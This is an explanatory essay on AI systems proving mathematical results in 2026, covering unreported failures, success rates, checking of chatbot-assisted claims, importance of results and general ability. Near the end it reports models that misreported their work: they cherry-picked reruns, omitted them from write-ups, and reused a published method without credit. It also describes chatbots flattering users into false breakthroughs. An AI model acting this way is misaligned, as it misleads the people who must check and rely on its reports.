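People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so it is the clearest case of a problem they would probably not have solved soon without AI. It is much less clear whether Claude could have proved it for a non-mathematician. Sumner asked for a proof in August and did not get one, while Alpöge had one by November. But Anthropic's models may have improved in between, so the different results could be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model, or both. A fairer test would be to run only Sumner's prompts on the model Alpöge used, without access to the finished proof.

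## How many attempts failed, and does it matter?

Anthropic disclosed that Claude had tried 650 ideas without success before it improved the Riemann bound in August, but companies seldom publish their failures. When OpenAI released ten results on 1 August, Willison (2026) understood that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without getting a result. Terence Tao complained more generally that "successes are announced and failures are not" in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom.

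Selective reporting of solved problems hides the success rate. A mathematician has good reason to try a system on a new problem if it has solved 10 out of 12, but should expect it to fail if it has solved 10 out of 4,000. The list of solved problems would look the same in both cases. A company can also make its list longer by paying for more attempts, even if its model has not improved.

### OpenAI's October release

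On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some reports give 719 papers, the number left after three withdrawals. Others give 377 results, perhaps because OpenAI kept updating the collection.

This time the company also gave the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9.3 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The claimed full solutions therefore cover about 5.9 per cent of the problems attempted.

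How impressive 5.9 per cent is depends on which problems the model attempted. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in one AI-generated ranking. Even if OpenAI's model attempted all 500, its rate on them was 18 per cent, about twice its overall rate. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. The earlier problems may have been easier, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

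OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000, which doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. If the model tried each problem once and a failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI would have paid for about 17 attempts per full solution, or between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary. OpenAI says that its partial version of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, so that result probably took much more than the three-hour average.

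OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. These 17 papers make up 2.4 per cent of the total, but four days is a short time to find mistakes. Nick Katz needed about two months to find the gap in Wiles's proof.

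The withdrawals also show that an error in one paper can undermine others that rely on it. For example, one claimed result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed at the time. A mistake in either could remove several results from the count.

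Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, readers can examine the proofs, but they can't check OpenAI's claim or see whether a problem got one attempt or fifty. They also couldn't run the model themselves, because OpenAI had not released it, so they have to take the company's word for the success rate.

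An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but refused this request. It said it needed such tests to develop its tools and was working towards releasing the model.

### What the failures cost

Adamczewski and Bloom measured a success rate under rules they fixed in advance. In their benchmark of 68 difficult Erdős conjectures, each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

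Astra spent roughly $10,000 per Erdős conjecture it settled, because it also used up its budget on 66 unsuccessful attempts. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so counting only those would understate the cost per solution by a factor of more than 40.

The fixed rules also excluded a result that a company would surely have announced. Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about how small the numbers in a set can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. The testers had mistakenly set the budget too high because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and this attempt cost $405. They therefore left it out of the score and reported it separately.

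They then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. The total bill rose to over $220,000, and the number of conjectures settled rose to five:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others with at least two completed attempts | 0 of 172 |

The 3 per cent success rate is an average over conjectures that seem to have had very different chances of being settled. Astra settled two of them on every attempt, and repeated attempts made no difference to most of the others. Paying for several attempts helped only with the remaining three, which Astra settled on some attempts but not others, so a larger budget probably wouldn't eventually settle them all. A mathematician with a new problem can't tell beforehand which of these groups it belongs to.

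### Google DeepMind's run over 700 Erdős problems

An earlier run shows how much a first count of solutions can shrink. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind set Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, to work on all 700 problems then marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the whole tally:

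| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Most of the correct answers were therefore worthless. In many of the 50 cases, Aletheia had used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's website. In others, the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. The website had copied Problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but his wording was faulty. Lean would not have caught these errors, since it would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

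Of the 13 remaining answers, five pointed to a published solution, three rediscovered one, and five were new, though three of the new ones settled only part of a problem. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), counts four. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

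This run produced 13 answers from 700 problems, or 1.9 per cent. *From Solvers to Research* warns that this figure does not measure how often the AI proved something, because the 13 include answers found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open. Counting only the apparently new answers gives 0.7 per cent, and counting only complete solutions gives 0.3 per cent.

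The team published the failures on Tao's advice. Feng and colleagues add that people who argue that AI accelerates science usually count the time it saved on a success but not the time spent checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. In their project, the slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem.

### How far success rates have risen

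| Date | System | Problems | Settled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems marked "open" | 5, three of them partly | 0.7% |
| September 2026 | Four models released before GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 0 | 0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same 68 | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 in many fields | About 234 | 5.9% |

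These tests used different problems and budgets, so their percentages don't establish a trend. But the comparison probably understates the progress. Most of Aletheia's successes were on problems that experts had neglected, whereas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

The fairest comparison is within the benchmark, where all the models faced the same conjectures. Astra settled two and the other models settled none. That is a small difference, but Astra settled both again in every later attempt, so it was not just lucky.

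By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25 per cent, had a solution. That figure isn't directly comparable to September's 3 per cent success rate, because it counts solutions by anyone at any cost. Still, someone who had seen only the September figure would have badly underestimated how many conjectures would soon be solved.

### Do the failures weaken a proof?

In some sciences, hidden failures can make a published result worthless. Suppose a company tests 20 useless drugs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one will look effective is 64 per cent. If one does and the company publishes only that trial, readers will see apparently good evidence for a drug that does nothing.

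A proof is different because if Lean accepts it and the statement is the right one, the theorem is true, whether the model failed on no other problems or on 3,600. Nobody doubts Fermat's Last Theorem because Wiles's first version failed. It is reasonable to ask about the failures, but the answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

We need to count the failures to know what a solution costs and whether it is worth giving the model another problem. The count also matters for forecasts. If a company announces twice as many solutions as last year, its model may be better, or the company may have tried twice as many problems. Only the success rate on comparable problems can distinguish these explanations.

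However, failures do affect our confidence in a result when the check is imperfect, because the more wrong answers people submit, the more will pass. If a model writes 3,600 wrong proofs and a referee misses the error in one out of every 50, the referee will approve 72 wrong proofs.

### Claims by amateurs working with chatbots

The largest group of uncounted failures comes from the many people without research experience who have become convinced, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made a scientific breakthrough. The best-known advice for them is *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by the user eggsyntax. The post gives no success rate, but eggsyntax writes that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs.

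When real breakthroughs are rare, even a good check can be misleading. As an invented example, suppose that 1 claim in 1,000 is right, and that a check passes 95 per cent of right claims and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 claims, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The table compares this check with a stricter one, which passes only 1 in 10,000 wrong claims:

| | Ordinary check | Strict check |
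|---|---|---|
| Right claims that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong claims that pass | 4,995 | About 10 |
| Chance that a claim that passes is right | About 2% | About 90% |

The ordinary check is right 95 per cent of the time, but a claim that passes it is still almost certainly wrong. Making the check better at recognizing right claims would hardly help, because the chance that a passing claim is right depends mainly on how many wrong claims get through. Even if the check passed all 100 right claims, that chance would still be about 2 per cent.

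A second check of the same quality would raise the chance to about 27 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two chatbots trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds much less.

The result also depends on who is making the claims. If 1 in 10 claims from experienced specialists is right, one that passes the ordinary check has a 68 per cent chance of being right. A mathematician who reads a colleague's proof but ignores a stranger's may therefore be making sensible use of limited time. But the occasional stranger with a correct proof will struggle to get it read.

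The DeepMind run gives some idea of how well a language model can check answers. Aletheia's verifier accepted 137 wrong answers. At most 625 of the 700 answers were clearly wrong, so it accepted at least 22 per cent of the wrong ones. Newer models are probably better, but a check would have to be thousands of times stricter to match the one in the right-hand column.

### Practical tests

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* lists warning signs. One is that the chatbot confirmed the breakthrough during a long conversation, or with its memory of earlier conversations switched on. Another is that the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the field. The theory may combine several fields, invent its own terms and rely on words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "fractal". The chatbot may also have praised the person's brilliance, or treated their doubts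 as a sign that they were right.

The first test takes a few minutes. The person should give a written summary to a leading model with which they haven't discussed the idea, using a new account or turning memory and personalization off. They should ask for a critical analysis of whether the work is valid and new, without revealing who wrote it, because chatbots tend to encourage people who present an idea as their own. They should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. If the answer is critical, they should not take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably persuade them to dismiss the criticism.

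The second test is to publicly register a specific, measurable prediction, then run an experiment that could prove it wrong. According to eggsyntax, people should ask scientists for feedback only after that, and should send them the shortest possible description of the idea with links to the data.

The first test is useful mainly when the idea fails it. A clear explanation of an error is useful whatever its source, but a claim that a chatbot approves still has about a 2 per cent chance of being correct. The second test is much stricter, because a wrong theory is unlikely to predict a precise measurement by luck.

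One commenter objected that the second test is too strict, because scientists also explain existing data or build instruments, and often leave the experiment to others. The commenter would rather ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that anyone fooled by a chatbot would assume the exception applied to them. Another commenter suggested asking the chatbot for related work, which chatbots are good at finding, as the literature searches on Erdős problems showed.

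The post exempts pure mathematics from the second test without offering a replacement. Lean can now serve as one. An amateur can ask an AI agent to formalize a proof, then check the formal proof with Comparator. If the formal statement comes from Mathlib or an expert, very few wrong proofs will pass. If the agent writes the statement, the amateur may get a correct proof of something trivial, like 50 of Aletheia's answers.

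Even then, the result may not be new, as Kevin Barreto found after posting his proof of Erdős Problem 333.

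## What makes a solved problem important?

A result can be correct, new and produced entirely by AI, yet matter to almost nobody. Mathematicians judge a result's importance partly by what they knew about the problem beforehand, such as how long it had been open, and partly by what the solution leads to.

### Age, lists and advance ratings

How long a problem stays open depends on how many people work on it as well as how hard it is. Many Erdős problems stayed open for decades because hardly anyone had tried them. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's October release proved, dates only from 2002, but computer scientists had built a whole theory on the assumption that it was true.

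A problem's place on a well-known list shows that somebody thought it important before anyone knew whether AI could solve it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that with earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This doubt is harder to raise about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had so often named it in advance as a test. But lists are short, and a result can be important without solving a problem on any of them.

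Experts can also rate problems in advance. Mathematicians proposed the problems in Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems, and three editors helped to rate them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but it is not a priority for any large research programme.
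- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this.
- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to learn the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which could be one of the best of the year.

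These definitions mostly judge importance by who would take notice. Assigning a problem's tier beforehand also makes it harder to call the problem trivial once a machine has solved it. When in doubt, Epoch AI chose the lower tier. The first problem AI solved was only Moderately Interesting, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

The collection leaves out a lot because a program must be able to check each answer. Dan Romik, one of the editors, notes in comments for Epoch AI that it could have included a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. He also predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. Three months after the collection launched in July, OpenAI released 372 results. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among them.

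The editors don't always agree with each other. Daniel Litt writes that he does not care for some of the problems. Thomas Bloom warns that the importance of a solution "may take years or decades to become evident".

### Consequences, methods and practical use

The Unique Games Conjecture was important because of its consequences. For example, consider the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The conjecture would also settle many similar questions in the same way.

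However, OpenAI's release also proves the main applications without using the conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, pointed this out in messages that her husband, Aaronson, quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). These applications are still as important, but they no longer depend on the conjecture, so they are a weaker reason to value its proof.

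A solved problem is also more important if its solution introduces methods that people can use elsewhere. Bloom says the disproof of the unit distance conjecture added deep results from number theory to the tools of combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. In July, Epoch AI still thought that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The Unique Games proof may be an exception, since Moshkovitz says it "invents a completely new bizarre code". But she also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and people need to understand a method before they can reuse it.

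The mathematician Bryan Birch proposed that a machine's discovery should be important enough to start new research. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to automate part of that judgement by scoring how far a machine's conjecture lies from a cluster of well-known ones. But a conjecture can be unusual because it is original or because it is wrong, and Das suggests using the same score to detect errors. The score therefore can't replace an expert's opinion.

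Judged by practical use, almost all of these results would rank near the bottom. For example, one of OpenAI's October papers speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and has many uses. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. The new method raises log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, this would reduce the work by a few parts in a trillion at most, and any extra overhead would wipe out the gain.

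Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. That is plausible, though nobody can yet tell which ones. Practical value may therefore depend on understanding, so the two are not independent measures of importance.

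### The quasi-Riemann theorem

OpenAI's best-known October result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from thin regions along the strip's edges that keep narrowing higher up. The quasi-Riemann theorem excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, there are also none with a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

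The theorem lets mathematicians prove more about prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to x, and its error depends on how far the zeros are from the centre line. The theorem limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes up to 10^80. Ignoring smaller factors, the theorem limits the error in that estimate to 10^70, and the hypothesis would limit it to 10^40. Before October, nobody had proved a limit of this form with any fixed power below 1.

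*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) summarizes the proof, which calculates one average in two ways. The first calculation limits how large the average can be. The second splits the average into small terms and a main term, which contains 1 divided by a function related to zeta. That fraction grows without bound near any zero of the function, and a zero too far to the right would make the main term larger than the limit.

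The boundary comes from the formula 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ controls the size of some prime factors that the proof builds into the average. OpenAI's model set ℓ = 1/6, which gives 11/12 − 1/24 = 7/8.

Leech and colleagues scored the theorem four days after its release:

| Measure | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Significance | Unprecedented if true, because many other results no longer need an unproved assumption |
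| Formalization | Yes, with a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's definition of zeta |
| Originality | Perhaps not much: a new sieve, and a way to make two existing methods compatible |
| Follow-up work | Yes, including four other papers in the same release |
| Practical value | None |

A formal proof is evidence that the theorem is correct, not that it is important. Liu notes that the Lean proof does not cover the applications that appear later in OpenAI's paper.

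The theorem has no practical value even though it removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, such as a common test for prime numbers. Each round of the random version misses a non-prime at most one time in four, so 50 rounds would miss it less than once in 10^30, which is already as reliable as anyone needs.

Experts agreed that the result is significant. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the theorem. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

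Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it didn't. That makes no difference to people who wanted to use the theorem, but it may disappoint those who hoped the problem would lead to new concepts.

The follow-up papers show why it is unwise just to count them. On 10 October, Liu raised ℓ slightly and moved the boundary from 0.875 to 0.874957. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) then moved it to 0.8748867. Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown used the theorem in *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026). This constant is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. On 20 November the proof of the full hypothesis made these bounds obsolete by moving the boundary for zeta to 1/2 and showing that the constant is zero.

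That proof also shows how much a result's importance can depend on whether it is measured by fame or by new consequences. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, is much more famous than the quasi-Riemann theorem, but if Radziwiłł is right, most of the hypothesis's consequences had already followed from the weaker theorem in October. The October result may therefore have had more new consequences, although it would have added almost nothing if it had come second.

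The October proof is still valuable because people understand it. Quanta Magazine reported that experts had worked through it within two weeks. In November, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026) offered an argument meant to be shorter and more readable. It excludes only zeros with a real part above 599/600, a much weaker result, but readers may learn more from it.

### Tao's worry about undigested solutions

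On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Terence Tao argued that the problem was not important for its direct physical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids and know from experience how well their simulations work. A proof that the equations can or cannot blow up would interest them but would not radically change weather forecasts or climate models.

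Tao valued the problem as a source of further advances in mathematics. He had thought it could become one of the best examples of AI helping mathematicians solve a problem and prepare for the next one, but he now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose. A famous open problem gives people a reason to spend years developing new tools. A solution that nobody understands may take away that reason without giving them the tools.

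In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. The problems provide long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Aaronson replies to objections of this kind that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, and that protecting them would serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public.

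I think that is a good reply to anyone who wants to reserve the problems for humans, but it does not answer Tao, because the ideas he fears losing could have been useful to everyone.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's September proof came with a paper and built on a strategy specialists already knew, and number theorists quickly understood the quasi-Riemann proof. But the October release contained 722 papers, far more than the few specialists in each area could study at once. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that later that month, OpenAI announced three more results that it had already given to outside experts, whom it calls "shepherds", to complete.

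### Can AI solve mathematics as it "solved" chess?

Tristan Buckmaster compared the Navier–Stokes result to Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject the idea that AI has now "solved" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess. (Strictly speaking, chess isn't solved either: computers beat the best players, but nobody has proved what happens if both sides play perfectly.)

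They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a theorem is true and gives them ideas they can use. They think a real solution needs both. A Lean proof alone gives an answer without explaining it, like the "42" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They are equally critical of brilliant ideas without complete proofs, which can also block progress because nobody knows what is safe to build on.

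Their definition of a solution is stricter than ordinary usage. Most people would say that Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem in 1976, although nobody could follow the computer's part by hand. The definition also implies that if there were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood, the problem would stay unsolved until somebody explained the proof, even if no step changed. It seems clearer to say that such a problem is solved but its solution is poorly understood.

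Their other argument is stronger. The rules of chess fix a player's aim, but mathematicians also develop concepts, choose questions and connect separate fields. A machine that answered every question people gave it would still not settle which questions to ask.

### The value of an answer before anyone understands it

Levent Alpöge called his 250,000-page attempt to write out the Riemann proof an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he did not fully understand.

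The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog, Persiflage. He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari still tells students that understanding is the goal, but he thinks mathematicians can begin working toward it now that the proof has been released.

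A reader added that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. The comparison is imperfect, because people wrote that proof and understood the parts they wrote. But Calegari's main point holds, because keeping the Riemann proof secret would not have helped anyone understand it, and Ji's paper shows that people can simplify an AI proof after its release.

A bare answer can also correct mistakes and save wasted effort. An influential 1996 paper claimed that a mathematical object could not exist, which may be why people struggled to find it. Alpöge then produced one with AI. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong, although they have only begun to work through the new proof. Hakimoglu-Brown also relied on a bare answer, using the quasi-Riemann theorem as a stated assumption without examining its proof.

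Mathematicians have also long treated solving famous problems as important in itself. Erdős offered money for answers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof in the October release, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)). It would be inconsistent to decide that answers never mattered just because machines now produce them. But in the past, people could rarely find a difficult proof without understanding its main ideas, so the prizes rewarded answers and understanding together and don't show which one mathematicians valued more.

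### Credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward understanding directly, by giving "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?", and he includes those that only experts can follow.

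A proof often begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The explanation may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, then repair it. It should also make clear why the theorem was worth proving. Sanderson's test is to ask whether the reader can see where each new idea came from.

Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample passes most of this test, because it starts from familiar facts about cubics. It falls short only at the last step, which he could verify but not fully motivate.

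Sanderson acknowledges that judging explanations is more subjective than checking proofs, and that there will never be an equivalent of the proof checker Lean for them. He also admits that the proposal could look self-serving, though he works outside academia and would not need the credit. As an example of the present imbalance, he cites Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of expert introductions. Gowers said that his Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such work.

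A more serious difficulty is that AI can also explain proofs. When Moshkovitz could not find clear statements of two key properties in the Unique Games paper, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which pieced them together from claims throughout the text. If models become better at this than people, explanations will be no more reliable than proofs as a sign of what a mathematician contributed. Readers would still benefit from understanding the mathematics, whoever explained it.

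## Does solving hard problems show general ability?

Many people are interested in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly because of what else the system that found it might be able to do. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. People need general intelligence to solve problems like this one.
2. An AI system has solved it.
3. So the system has general intelligence.

The first premise is about people and the second is about a machine, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also needs the assumption that a machine can solve the problem only by using the same broad abilities people use.

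### Deep Blue

Chess is the best-known case in which that assumption failed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and scored them using rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not play draughts or discuss its chess games.

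A chess title is reasonable evidence of a person's general ability. Anyone who can learn to play at that level can almost certainly read a contract or plan a journey, because people learn all these things with the same brain. Deep Blue's engineers built only what it needed to play chess, so its skill at chess was not evidence of other abilities. The same is true of AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein shapes.

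Scientific problems may resemble chess in this respect. King argues that science suits AI because it is abstract, like chess and Go, and because a system working on one scientific problem doesn't need to know much about the rest of the world. He adds that nature doesn't try to deceive the scientist, while a rival in business or politics might. King offers these as reasons to expect AI to succeed in science, but they also make that success weaker evidence that a system could cope with business or politics.

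### One model in many fields

The argument is stronger if one model solves hard problems in many unrelated fields without being rebuilt for each one. Its developers couldn't have built a separate specialized system like Deep Blue for every field, so the model would have to have some ability that carries over from one field to another.

The best evidence of this kind in physics comes from Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for problems related to current research, with no published solution and an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. The specialists supplied 50, on subjects from airflow over a flat plate to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but no physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them.

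One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper about a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically while correctly handling the points where they break down. One of the paper's own authors took about a day to do this.

Five AI agents attempted all 50 problems without hints. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers had at first been marked wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but not lower it. This probably made little difference, since a model is very unlikely to match a long string of digits by accident.

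The problem Astra missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved it, and the intended solution depended partly on wordplay.

Without internet access, Astra still solved 46 problems, including some that no human could have started without looking up a paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. This helps explain the models' breadth, but it also makes the result weaker evidence of general ability. Specialists made many of the problems by changing the details of calculations they had already published, so the methods were in print. A model that can apply any published method is extremely useful, but it may do worse where nobody has published one.

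### How long a task can AI complete?

METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour on mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

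The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62.

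Doubling the horizon also doesn't mean doubling ability. The statistician William Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

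Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. It is therefore safer to ask which tasks a model can do than how much general ability it has.

METR's time horizons are strong evidence that models can work for much longer without losing track of the task, but weaker evidence of broad ability, because most of the tasks involve software.

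### Where the same models do badly

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the same model did poorly on a different kind of task that Epoch AI gave it.

Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

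On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 per cent. It seems to have been based on older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and picked out the good scores, which can make a useless method look effective. For example, if scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

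The comparison was harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most ideas that researchers try fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The result shows that the models fell well short of a successful paper, but not that they were worse than the average researcher. The misleading write-ups are harder to excuse, because somebody has to check every claim before using the work.

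Newer models had probably learned about the published method in training, which should have given them an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. So the method was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

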